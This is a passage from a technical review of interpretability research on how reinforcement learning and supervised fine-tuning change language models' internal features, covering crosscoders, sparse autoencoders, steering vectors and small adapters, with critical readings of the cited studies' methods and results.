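The residual stream of Qwen2.5-1.5B has 1,536 numbers for each token, and a single one of them rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites this vector as a sum of a few features from a much longer list, called a dictionary. For an activation vector h, it computes a strength fₖ for each feature k and then rebuilds the vector:

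fₖ = max(0, eₖ · h + bₖ)

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + c

The vector eₖ detects the feature, dₖ is the feature's direction, and bₖ and c are constants. The SAE learns all of them by reducing the squared difference between h and the rebuilt vector while keeping most strengths at zero. Some SAEs keep them at zero with an L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to the strengths, while TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the largest strengths and set the rest to zero. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the text on which it is strongest. If that text is mostly line breaks, for example, they would label the feature as formatting.

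Two SAEs trained separately number their features arbitrarily, so feature 2,026 in one has no particular relation to feature 2,026 in the other. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one dictionary for several models at once. Each feature has a single strength but a separate direction in each model:

fₖ = max(0, eₖ(base) · h(base) + eₖ(trained) · h(trained) + bₖ)

h(base) ≈ f₁d₁(base) + f₂d₂(base) + … + c(base)

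h(trained) ≈ f₁d₁(trained) + f₂d₂(trained) + … + c(trained)

With an L1 penalty, the loss is

loss = squared error for both models + β × [ sum over all features of fₖ × (length of dₖ(base) + length of dₖ(trained)) ]

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If a feature helps to rebuild only one model's activations, its direction in the other model should shrink towards zero. This gives a score for which model the feature belongs to:

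score = size of dₖ(trained) / [ size of dₖ(base) + size of dₖ(trained) ]

A score of 0.5 means that both models use the feature equally. A score near 1 suggests that only the trained model has the feature, and a score near 0 suggests that only the base model has it. A feature with size 2 in the base model and 8 in the trained model scores 0.8.

### Features that seem to belong to one model

Shi and colleagues applied this score to the matched SFT and RL models described earlier. They trained one crosscoder on the base model and its SFT version, and another on the base model and its RL version, using activations from the middle layer. Most features scored close to 0.5 in both crosscoders.

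After SFT, many features scored above 0.8, some of them close to 1, while others scored near 0, as if SFT had dropped them. After RL, very few features scored near either extreme. Shi and colleagues found the same contrast with a crosscoder that covered all three models, where the score is each model's share of the feature's total size. They also found it in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They conclude that SFT introduces many specialised features and discards existing ones, while RL largely preserves the base model's features.

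Differences in the training settings could produce some of this contrast. The learning rate was 50 times higher for SFT than for RL, and learning rate also accounts for much of the difference in how many weights the two methods change. The SFT model had also learned to write like its teacher, Qwen3-32B. Half of the text used to train the crosscoders was reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, which resembles the SFT model's training data more than ordinary text does.

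The crosscoder can also exaggerate how many features belong to only one model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) traced this problem to the L1 penalty, which can hide a shared feature in two ways.

One source of error is shrinkage, in which the penalty on a direction's length reduces a weak direction to zero. Suppose a concept has size 1 in the trained model and 0.2 in the base model, and the penalty is 0.4 per unit of length. A base direction of length d then adds (0.2 − d)² + 0.4d to the loss, which is lowest when d is zero. For the trained model, (1 − d)² + 0.4d is lowest when d is 0.8. The feature therefore scores 1, as if the base model lacked the concept, even though the base model has it at a fifth of the trained model's strength.

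The other is decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits a shared concept into two features. A shared feature with strength 3 and length 1 in each model has a penalty of 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. Two separate features, one for each model, have the same total penalty, 3 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 6, and rebuild the activations equally well, so the loss does not favor the shared version.

Minder and colleagues checked how common these errors are by comparing the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Their L1 crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model. For each feature, they measured how well its chat direction explained the base model's activations, compared with the chat model's. Most of the features were present in both models. The crosscoder had also produced 109 pairs of features, one for each model, that pointed in almost the same direction.

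A crosscoder that keeps only a limited number of the strongest feature activations across a batch of text largely avoided both errors, because splitting a concept into two features uses two of those activations instead of one. Minder and colleagues saw similar effects when they compared models trained with RL for reasoning.

Shi and colleagues used an L1 penalty, so some of the features they assign to one model probably exist in both. The penalty was the same for SFT and RL, so it doesn't by itself explain why SFT produced more extreme scores. But these misassignments should be more common after SFT if SFT makes larger changes than RL to how strongly, or in which texts, a model uses its concepts. In 60% of Minder and colleagues' matched pairs, for instance, the two features were mainly active on different texts. The scores are therefore good evidence that this SFT run changed the activations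 more than the RL run did, but weak evidence that it created new features.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* presents its own crosscoder analysis and reaches the opposite conclusion about new features. It reports that SFT on written-out reasoning repurposes features the base model already has and suppresses some that only the base model uses. The model did not learn to reason when the researchers blocked training through the shared features, but it still learned when they blocked training through the base-only features. If that holds more widely, suppressing base-only features is a side effect of SFT that better training could avoid.

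Minder and colleagues acknowledge that even their improved crosscoder can't distinguish a concept learned in training from an old concept that the model now uses in different places, so it can't settle whether training adds new features. Over full responses, the part of the activations that their crosscoders failed to reconstruct held at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour as the features did.

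### When the features appear

Shi and colleagues also saved five versions, or checkpoints, of each model during training and trained a new crosscoder for each one. They listed the 50 highest-scoring features at each checkpoint and counted how many appeared on more than one list. The SFT lists overlapped heavily from early in training, but consecutive RL lists shared almost no features until near the end. Shi and colleagues infer that features stabilize early in SFT but keep being replaced in RL.

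The numbering problem affects this comparison. Shi and colleagues point out the problem elsewhere in the paper and developed their three-model crosscoder because of it, but they describe no method for matching features across checkpoints.

The SFT overlap is too large to be chance, since two random lists of 50 from a dictionary of 10,000 features would share only 0.25 features on average. The feature numbering must therefore have partly carried over between crosscoders, perhaps because each started from the same random weights. RL's low overlap could still come from noise. If nearly all RL features score close to 0.5, tiny differences decide which ones rank in the top 50, and a slightly different crosscoder would produce a different list. Training two crosscoders on the same RL checkpoint from different random starts would show how much of the turnover is real.

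In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du and colleagues avoided the matching problem by tracking a fixed set of features. Most of the growth in those features came in the first 50 steps of RL. Judging by their batch size, Shi and colleagues saved their first RL checkpoint after about 73 steps, when a similar early change would have been mostly over. The two studies used different models and data, but their accounts of when RL changes features are hard to reconcile.

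### Switching features off and on

To find features that cause RL's gains outside mathematics, Shi and colleagues used five multiple-choice tests of science, medicine and everyday knowledge. From each test they took the questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right. They measured how much stronger each feature was in the RL model at the final token, and kept the features that exceeded a threshold on all five tests. This left 50 features for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B.

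They then set these features to zero in the RL model, or to a fixed high value in the base model. The table shows the change in accuracy on the selected questions, in percentage points.

| Model | Features | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | HeadQA | SciQ | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B after RL | Off | −46.2 | −43.9 | −21.2 | −14.0 | −33.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after RL | Off | −21.9 | −24.4 | −23.8 | −44.4 | −20.0 |
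| Qwen3-4B-Base | Amplified | +36.3 | +36.0 | +21.2 | +38.0 | +33.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Amplified | +12.5 | +24.4 | +14.3 | +55.6 | +40.0 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that the base model has the necessary knowledge but doesn't normally activate it. The choice of questions exaggerates these results. It includes only questions that the RL model got right and the base model got wrong, so changing the RL model can only lower its accuracy from 100%, and changing the base model can only raise its accuracy from 0%.

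Most of these questions have four options, so a base model that started to answer at random would get about 25% right. The average gains were 33 points for Qwen3-4B-Base and 29 points for Qwen2.5-7B. Only a few results, such as the 55.6 points on SciQ, are well above what random answers would give.

The problem is clearest on PIQA, one of two further tests that were not used to choose the features. Each PIQA question has two options, so changing a wrong answer always makes it right. Amplifying the features raised the base models' accuracy by 28.2 and 32.9 points, but this shows only that they changed about three answers in ten.

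A fair test would amplify or remove the same number of randomly chosen features of similar strength. Shi and colleagues don't report such a test, or whether the same change makes the base model fail questions it already got right. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* reports a much smaller gain of 3.46% from steering base models with reasoning features.

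Even if the 50 features matter, they may not be features for reasoning. Shi and colleagues kept only the features that five tests had in common, and all five tests are multiple-choice. Features that help a model pick an option in the expected way would meet this criterion and also help on new multiple-choice tests. This is a real possibility for Qwen3-4B-Base, which scored no better than guessing on CommonsenseQA before training. None of the interventions used mathematics problems, so they don't show what causes RL's gains in mathematics.

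### One dictionary for a whole RL run

Du and colleagues solved the numbering problem by training a single SAE on activations from the starting model and every RL checkpoint together. Each feature then has the same direction throughout, and they could define its drift simply:

drift = average strength at the end of RL − average strength before RL

Their main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been fine-tuned. They trained it with GRPO for 600 steps and saved a checkpoint every 50 steps. The SAE took its input from layer 27 of 28 and had 12,288 features, with 32 active at a time.

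The features changed gradually, and about ten of them accounted for most of the change. Changes were largest near the output, with a maximum drift of 0.013 at layers 6 and 13, 0.032 at layer 24 and 0.060 at layer 27. Another table in the paper lists drifts of up to 0.81 for single features at layer 27, so drift sizes are not comparable between analyses. By the end of RL, the active features still overlapped with the original set by about 72%.

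Most features that grew stronger were active on paragraph breaks, the start of a new step or the marks around a formula. Those that grew weaker were active on the people, objects and units in a problem, or on linking text. The same kinds of feature grew stronger in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Du and colleagues conclude that short RL training changes how the model organises its solution much more than how it represents the problem.

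Some of these features could be mathematical as well. The one with the largest increase was active on arithmetic operators such as plus signs. A model that writes more operators may be setting out calculations it used to skip, which can prevent mistakes.

Du and colleagues measured drift at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any of its solution, and this choice also favours features of layout. At that token, a layer close to the output mainly prepares the first words of the answer, so a change in how the model carries out a later step might not appear there. The SAE missed more than half of the variation in the activations, both before and after RL, so other changes may have gone undetected.

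### Better layout or better mathematics

Du and colleagues scored each solution in two ways. Strict accuracy requires a correct answer inside the tags or box that the RL reward demanded. Lenient accuracy accepts a correct answer in any format. They then steered the starting model, which means that they added the directions of the strengthened features to its activations while it wrote:

new activation = old activation + α × (sum of the chosen directions)

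| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Share of answers marked as required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Steered, α = 5 | 0.075 | 0.250 | 0.317 |
| Steered, α = 10 | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| Steered, α = 15 | 0.117 | 0.200 | 0.467 |
| Steered, α = 20 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.033 |
| After RL | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

At α = 10, steering raised strict accuracy slightly more than RL did. Steering in random directions, a kind of control that Shi and colleagues' experiment lacks, did not produce the same peak. The paper's abstract reports that steering recovered around 80% of RL's gain, but the scores in the table show a full recovery.

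Steering mainly reproduced a change of format. Strict accuracy is roughly lenient accuracy multiplied by the share of answers marked in the required format. If RL had raised only that share, to 0.533, and left lenient accuracy at 0.275, strict accuracy would still have risen to about 0.147. The reported error ranges suggest a test of 120 problems, in which case RL improved lenient accuracy by four problems and steering improved it by seven, and either gain could be due to chance.

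A model trained with GRPO on GSM8K showed the same pattern on MATH500, where its strict accuracy rose by 13 points but its lenient accuracy by only 3. Yang similarly found that, under short token limits, RL gained mostly by finishing more solutions. Du and colleagues' starting model put only 9% of its answers in the required format, so RL had an unusually easy improvement to make first. A model that already used that format would have less to gain this way.

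RL had a larger effect after 2,000 further steps at a constant learning rate. The model then marked 98% of its answers in the required way, and its lenient accuracy was 0.408, compared with 0.300 for the starting model. This suggests that sustained RL also improved the model's mathematics. However, if the test again had 120 problems, the gain was 13 problems, which is less than twice its standard error when the two scores are treated as independent.

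Du and colleagues then tested whether RL had made new problems solvable. They took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with greedy decoding but got right after RL, and sampled the base model 64 times on each. The base model solved 23.5% of them on average with one try, 78% within 8 tries and all 29 within 64. This agrees with the earlier sampling studies, but GSM8K problems are easy for this model. With only 29 problems tested, the base model might also be unable to solve up to about 10% of such problems.

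Adding worked examples to the prompt was another way to measure how much ability the model had before RL. On GSM8K, the examples raised the untrained model's accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost the 76.0% that RL reached without them. On the harder MATH500, they raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, while RL reached 61.4%. The gain from the examples was therefore nearly as large as RL's on the easier problems, but little more than a third as large on the harder ones.

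The study also found features that matter for the calculations. Du and colleagues selected a small set that was active in rare correct solutions, on difficult problems and late in the model's output. Removing these features from the RL model lowered lenient accuracy from 0.358 to 0.242 on GSM8K and from 0.208 to 0.117 on MATH500. In one example, the model without these features kept its usual layout but got the numbers wrong. Removing formatting features, or random sets of the same size, had almost no effect on accuracy.

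Amplifying the same arithmetic features in the starting model recovered only about 6 points of a 34-point gain. Du and colleagues observed that these features stay active throughout a solution in the RL model but fade in the starting model. This would fit the earlier evidence that RL mainly improves reliability. But a model may need these features for arithmetic with or without RL. Removing them from the starting model as well would show whether RL made the model depend on them more.

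Du and colleagues included no SFT model, so their results can't show that the emphasis on layout is specific to RL. SFT on solutions in the required format would presumably produce it too. They also describe a synthetic benchmark for testing whether RL can create new features, but report no results from it.

### Features that seem to emerge during RL

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 features that RL appears to create from scratch. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO for 58 steps. They used a temporal SAE, which is trained to keep some features steady across neighbouring tokens, to track 24,576 features in layer 16 over 29 checkpoints.

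They gave each feature a reasoning score. It compares the feature's share of all activity on a list of reasoning words with its share on other words:

reasoning score = share on reasoning words × (evenness across those words)^α − share on other words

Evenness runs from 0 to 1, and α sets its weight. The 13 features scored close to zero at the first few checkpoints and clearly above zero at the end. The paper describes four of them. One is active on the phrase that introduces the final answer, one on headings such as "Identify the condition", one on "we can write" before an equation, and one on words such as "using" and "start". The researchers conclude that the base model lacks these behaviours and that RL constructs them.

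A feature can be present in the model and still score near zero. If it accounts for 0.1% of the activity on reasoning words and 0.1% on other words, and is spread evenly, its score is zero. A feature can therefore seem to emerge when the model only starts to use it in different places. The researchers also never measured the base model, because their first checkpoint came after two steps of RL. They trained the SAE only on the final checkpoint. Du and colleagues' pooled dictionary is better suited to testing whether features emerge during RL, because it represents the model before, during and after RL.

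The four features are also more similar to Du and colleagues' than the two conclusions suggest. One concerns the phrase that introduces a final answer, which is formatting, and the other three concern how a solution is laid out and narrated. The researchers did not remove any of the 13 features to test whether the model depends on them.

The number of emerging features is a poor guide to progress. In the same study, the researchers trained one copy of the model on problems that the base model had solved in all eight attempts, a second on problems it had solved in some attempts, and a third on problems it had solved in none. They counted the features that emerged in only one of the three copies.

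| Training problems | Features that emerged only here | Average accuracy on five tests |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in all eight attempts | 5 | 33.6% |
| Solved in some attempts | 4 | 38.1% |
| Solved in none | 35 | 31.9% |

The base model averaged 30.9%. Training on the hardest problems produced by far the most emerging features but the smallest improvement. Rewarded solutions to these problems often relied on shortcuts, such as stating an answer with no working, and the researchers suspect that many of the 35 features are statistical artefacts.

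They came closest to a causal test when they gave more weight during training to tokens that preceded larger changes in reasoning features. Average accuracy rose from 36.7% with ordinary GRPO to 38.4%. Nearly all the difference came from solving three more problems on AMC and two more on AIME 2024, so it could easily be due to chance.

New concepts are easier to look for in a task where researchers can list the relevant ones in advance. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, used GRPO to train small models to play tic-tac-toe. They examined the models with SAEs trained on general text, so that the features would not simply reflect the game, and tested how clearly those features separated boards by whose turn it was, how far the game had gone and whether a player had to block a threat.

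In the middle of Qwen2.5-1.5B, RL made information about the stage of the game about 8.5 times as prominent and information about the player's turn about 17 times less prominent. Strategic situations and the board's symmetries remained weakly represented. Nagar and Tan conclude that RL changed which information dominates without adding or removing any. The exact ratios mean little because their measure relies on t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional data in two dimensions and can distort distances.

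The models improved at this game because RL taught them to choose better moves, not because it taught them the answer format. When Nagar and Tan forced the untrained models to use the required format, the models found the best move only 0.4% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 27% to 76% after RL. Even so, no new strategic concept stood out in the trained models' features. Nagar and Tan also tried SFT, but those models only repeated the prompt, so they could not be compared with the RL models.

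## Experiments that rebuild the gain inside the base model

Du et al. and Shi et al. steered models with features that grew stronger during RL, but their tests mostly checked answer format or used multiple-choice questions. Other researchers have tried to reproduce RL's whole gain in mathematics by adding a few directions to the base model's activations while leaving its weights unchanged. They recovered much of the gain, although part of this came from format or a better opening word. In the largest comparison, the same method recovered little of the gain from distillation, but it is unclear whether the cause is distillation itself or the method.

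The reasoning behind these experiments depends on how little a steering vector contains. It is one list of numbers, the same for every problem, so it can't hold the solution to any particular problem. The base model's own weights have to do the calculations. If a handful of vectors make the base model perform like the trained one, the base model already had most of what it needed. Researchers express the result as the share of the gap that steering closes:

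recovery = (steered accuracy − base accuracy) / (trained accuracy − base accuracy)

If the base model scores 60%, the trained model 90% and the steered base model 75%, recovery is 50%. Low recovery is harder to interpret than high recovery, because training may have added something new or the researchers may have failed to find the right vectors.

### Steering the base model with the trained model's help

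In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues built a hybrid in which the base model writes the solution and the trained model determines which vector to add. They substantially revised the method and conclusions in 2026. The procedure has four steps.

1. Collect about 430,000 sentences of reasoning that trained models wrote for 12,102 questions from MMLU-Pro, and average the trained model's activations over each sentence.
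2. Train a very small sparse autoencoder on these averages. It has between 5 and 50 features, instead of the usual thousands, and at most three can be active in a sentence. Each feature therefore acts as a category of sentence, such as "Performing Calculation Steps" or "Listing Given Data". A language model reads examples and names the categories.
3. Learn one steering vector per category in the base model. Take a solution up to the point where a sentence of that category begins, then adjust the vector until the base model gives a high probability to the trained model's next sentence and a low probability to its own.
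4. Let the base model solve new problems. At every token, run the trained model on the text so far, use its activations to identify the category that should come next, and add that category's vector to the base model's activations.

The categories are fairly stable. When Venhoff and colleagues trained the autoencoder for one 7-billion-parameter model from five random starts, on average 93% of the 15 categories matched between two runs. A person who labelled the same 15 categories without seeing the language model's labels agreed with them fully on eight and partly on six.

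In one example, the task is to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| for a quadratic ax² + bx + c that stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The answer is 17, which 8x² − 8x + 1 achieves. The base model's final answer was wrong. The hybrid also made a poor first estimate, but it checked the estimate, rejected it as too low and tried specific values until it found 17.

### Results for nine pairs of models

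The 2026 version covers nine pairs of base and trained models. Four of the trained models are Open-Reasoner-Zero models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained with RL directly from Qwen2.5. Another four are models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The ninth, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, was trained with both SFT and RL.

Recovery of the gain averaged about 76% for the four RL models. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* reports 11% for SFT in its abstract, but the four distilled pairs in its results table average 8.5%. The average reaches about 11% only if it includes QwQ-32B, which is not a pure SFT model.

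The comparison is clearest at 32 billion parameters, where both trained models started from Qwen2.5-32B and reached similar scores. The table gives accuracy on MATH500 in percent.

| Trained model | Base | Hybrid | Trained | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B (RL) | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (SFT) | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |

Steering added 20.7 points with the RL model's categories and 5.4 with the distilled model's. It also changed fewer tokens on average for the RL models (5% to 12%) than for the distilled ones (12% to 24%).

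Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation installs new ones. Their own figures support the conclusion about RL only with a qualification, because smaller models raise the 76% average. For the models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, about half of the gap remained on the harder test sets. That remainder could come from new ability, or from behaviour that 10 or 15 vectors can't express.

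### How much help the trained model gives

The hybrid needs the trained model at every token, so it doesn't show that the base model could reach these scores alone. Venhoff and colleagues argue that so few vectors can't contain the right words for hundreds of different problems. This is true of the vectors, but the trained model's activations determine which vector is used, and that choice depends on the problem. Picking one of 15 categories can convey almost four bits per token, and a three-digit answer takes about ten, so the choices at three tokens could be enough to convey the answer.

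The hybrid is unlikely to spell out answers in this way, since the categories describe kinds of step. A more realistic concern is that the signal reveals the base model's mistakes, which would happen if the trained model's activations trigger a check mainly after a wrong step. Knowing when to check, or when to try another method, can take as much mathematical skill as carrying out the step. In the quadratic problem, recognising that the first estimate was too low may have been the hardest part.

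Ablations in the 2025 version measure how much the timing matters. Besides the category vectors, that version used one general vector, trained on whole stretches of reasoning to capture their overall style. The table gives accuracy on MATH500 for Qwen2.5-32B, steered with help from QwQ-32B.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 63.4 |
| General vector only | 76.8 |
| General vector and random directions | 77.2 |
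| General vector and category vectors, chosen at random | 77.8 |
| Full hybrid | 84.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 86.4 |

Choosing the right category at the right time raised accuracy by 6.6 points over choosing at random, or 33 problems out of 500, which supports the claim that timing matters. But the general vector alone produced most of the full hybrid's gain in this case, 13.4 of 21 points. That vector applies a constant push towards the trained model's way of writing, regardless of which kind of step should come next.

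In the 2026 version, the base model and the hybrid received a bare question-and-answer prompt, while the trained models were instructed to reason step by step. Du and colleagues had nearly matched RL's gain on GSM8K just by putting worked examples in the base model's prompt, so a better prompt might have closed some of the gap that steering closed.

### Constant vectors trained with RL

In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze the base model's weights, added one vector to the residual stream after each layer, and trained only those vectors with RL. They needed no trained model to guide the base model. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, they trained 43,008 numbers instead of about 1.5 billion. Each layer's trained vector is the same at every token of every problem.

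The table gives accuracy on 500 MATH problems after training on other MATH problems.

| Model | Before training | Vectors only | All weights | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 51.4 | 44.5 | 116% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8 | 22.1 | 27.4 | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.5 | 50.8 | 52.4 | 92% |

Sinii and colleagues see these results as evidence that RL strengthens skills the base model already has. This conclusion relies on their stated assumption that a steering vector can amplify a model's existing features but can't create new ones. The assumption is reasonable but not strictly true. A constant vector shifts the input to every later layer, and because those layers are nonlinear, the shift can activate combinations of units that were never active together before.

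A bigger problem is that the scores before training greatly understate what the models could do. The reward required the final answer in a box, so a model that hadn't learned this convention scored almost nothing. Akgül and colleagues measured 29.8% for untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH500, compared with 1.5% here. Venhoff and colleagues measured 66.2% for untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, slightly more than the 65.3% it reached here with trained vectors. The teams used different prompts and sampling, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the vectors may have taught Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B little beyond how to present an answer.

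*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much the same team, shows what some of the vectors do. The team trained vectors for two models, sampled the trained models' solutions at a temperature of 1, and averaged accuracy over six mathematics tests.

| Version | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, sampled | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Untrained, greedy | 24.8 | 21.5 |
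| Vector at every layer | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| All weights trained | 43.8 | 26.4 |

Vectors at every layer recovered at least 96% of the gain over the base model's sampled solutions. A single vector in the middle of the Qwen model scored 40.1. But taking the most probable token at each step recovered 36% of the gain for Qwen and 67% for Llama, with no training. RL had largely made these models less random. This matches Qin and colleagues' finding that RL makes accuracy much less sensitive to temperature.

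The vector at the last layer is the easiest to understand because no later layer processes it, so it can only change the probabilities of tokens. In the Qwen model, it mainly raised the probability of "To" as the first word of the solution. Sinii and colleagues then put "To" at the start of the untrained model's solutions without adding any vector, and accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points under both greedy decoding and sampling. Together, greedy decoding and this one word bring the untrained model's score to about 35, more than two thirds of the way from its sampled score to the fully trained model's.

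Starting the answer with "To" is a clear case of elicitation, since the word contains no mathematics. It presumably leads the model into a worked solution instead of some other kind of text. In Llama the corresponding word was "Step", and the effect was smaller. In Qwen, the second-to-last vector instead acted mostly through the final MLP block. It promoted words that continue a calculation, such as "calculations" in place of "solution", which may keep the model from finishing too early.

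Vectors trained in one model often worked in a closely related one. When Sinii and colleagues moved vectors from a base model to its instruction-tuned version, the vectors produced 55% to 94% of the gain from vectors trained directly in that version. This suggests that the vectors act on structure from pretraining that instruction tuning leaves in place. However, vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse.

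These results also complicate Venhoff and colleagues' account of RL. On these tests, a model can gain almost as much as from full RL when the same constant vectors apply to every token, with no separate mechanism to choose when to apply each one. The base model's own layers may determine when each vector has its effect, since the same vector can have different effects in different contexts.

### Whether distillation installs new mechanisms

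Venhoff and colleagues' conclusion about distillation depends on low recovery, but recovery differed greatly between the two versions of their work. In 2025, the hybrid based on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B raised MATH500 accuracy from 59.4% to 74.6%, recovering 57% of the gap to the distilled model's 86.0%. In 2026, recovery for the same pair on the same test was 15%. Venhoff and colleagues had suggested in the 2025 version that distillation, like RL, mainly teaches a model when to use its existing skills.

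A change in how the steering strength is chosen could explain much of the difference. The 2025 hybrid tried several strengths at each steered position and kept the token to which the trained model gave the highest probability, so the trained model influenced the choice of words as well as the category. The 2026 version uses a small network to predict the strength, which makes the test cleaner, but other settings changed too. The distilled model's score rose from 86.0% to 97.5%, which widened the gap that steering had to close.

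The distilled and RL models also differ in more than the training method. The distilled models learned from R1, a far stronger model, and trained on different problems from the RL models. Some distilled models started from Llama or from Qwen's mathematics models, while all the RL models started from general Qwen2.5 models. At 1.5 billion parameters, the distilled model scored 93.4% and the RL model 58.6%, so steering had to reach a much higher score to match the distilled model. The 32-billion-parameter pairs avoid the differences in base model and score, but not those in teacher and data. Huan and colleagues' matched SFT and RL models would allow a fairer comparison, although their SFT solutions also came from a teacher.

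Venhoff and colleagues also found that when they learned the steering vectors, the loss fell much lower for the RL models' categories than for the distilled models'. They describe this as independent support for their first finding. But the loss measures how well the steered base model predicts the trained model's sentences. RL keeps a model's text close to what the base model would write, and distillation on R1's solutions doesn't, so the base model should predict an RL model's sentences better than a distilled model's even before steering. This difference in style could explain both findings.

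Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that low recovery may reflect a weak method instead of a new mechanism. Experiments with a slightly more flexible method suggest that the weak method is at least part of the explanation.

### A small adapter trained on a teacher's solutions

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 solutions from DeepSeek-R1. They trained one version in full and another with a rank-1 adapter on each of seven weight matrices in every layer. For an input x, an adapted matrix computes

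output = W x + (a · x) b

where W is the frozen matrix, and a and b are trained vectors. Like a steering vector, b is a fixed direction. But its strength, a · x, depends on the input, so the adapter can learn when to apply a direction as well as which one to apply.

| Test | Starting model | Rank-1 adapter | Full fine-tuning | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 73% |
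| MATH500 | 83.4 | 91.0 | 92.2 | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 49.0 | 58.1 | 59.1 | 90% |

The adapter has less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model, yet it recovered most of the gain on all three tests. On AIME, it solved 15 problems and the fully trained model solved 18. Like the small adapters used in RL, it has little room for new mathematical knowledge. These results suggest that a model can learn from a stronger model's solutions without acquiring many new mechanisms.

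The comparison with Venhoff and colleagues' distilled models is loose. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had already gone through other training and started from 83.4% on MATH500, so the gap was smaller. DeepSeek also used far more than 1,000 solutions, and Ward and colleagues expect that training on a larger dataset would teach circuits their models lack. The natural next experiment would be to train rank-1 adapters of the same size to imitate an RL model and a distilled model built from the same base model, and compare how much of each gain they recover.

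The adapter's directions were about as easy to interpret as individual MLP units. Many were active on mathematical symbols, on answers or on words that mark a change of direction in the reasoning, and one was consistently active on "Wait". Most of the adapter's effect came from the MLP blocks. The model still did better than the starting model after the attention adapters were removed, but removing the MLP adapters instead made it worse than the starting model on one of the three tests.

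Ward and colleagues then tried to use the directions as ordinary steering vectors, but the results were inconclusive. They had to make the vectors more than 50 times stronger than normal to see an effect, and the model then tended to write "Wait" over and over. The directions evidently work inside an adapter, so if they fail as constant vectors, a steering experiment can miss an improvement that needs only a tiny change to the weights.

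### A backtracking direction already in the base model

Models distilled from R1 often stop partway through a solution, write "Wait" and try something else. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the origin of this backtracking in Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version. They gave both models the same solutions, written by the distilled model, and recorded activations at layer 10 about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtracking event. They subtracted the average activation over the full solutions to get a direction for each model.

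The two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.74 (identical directions score 1, and unrelated ones about 0). When Ward and colleagues added the base model's direction to the distilled model, it backtracked much more often. This worked about as well as adding the distilled model's own direction. The base model's direction had little direct effect on the probability of "Wait", so it did more than make that word more likely. Directions for other kinds of reasoning step had much weaker effects.

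Neither direction made the base model backtrack. The base model therefore had a representation that could trigger backtracking, but it did not backtrack in response. Training on R1's solutions seems to have connected this existing representation to a new behaviour, which is partly elicitation and partly new learning.

The shared direction is not very surprising, because both models were reading text in which the writer was about to change course, and representing signs of doubt would help a model predict such text. The direction was active in many places without backtracking, and some backtracking occurred without it, so Ward and colleagues treat it as one part of a larger mechanism. They measured backtracking by counting words such as "wait" and "hmm" and studied only one distilled model, so the experiment does not show how much backtracking improves mathematics or whether RL repurposes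 representations in the same way.

Venhoff and colleagues could induce reasoning behaviours in base models because they adjusted each vector until the base model predicted the trained model's sentences, instead of averaging existing activations. A vector found this way can induce behaviours that an average can't, but it also carries information from the trained model's text and may not match anything the base model represents by itself.

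### Transplanting patterns of reasoning

A steering vector describes one kind of step, while a solution also depends on how one step leads to the next. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, modelled these sequences. They took the activations at the end of each sentence and compressed them into a short vector z. They then assumed that the model is always in one of a few hidden states, each with its own rule for the next vector:

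next z = A z + b + noise

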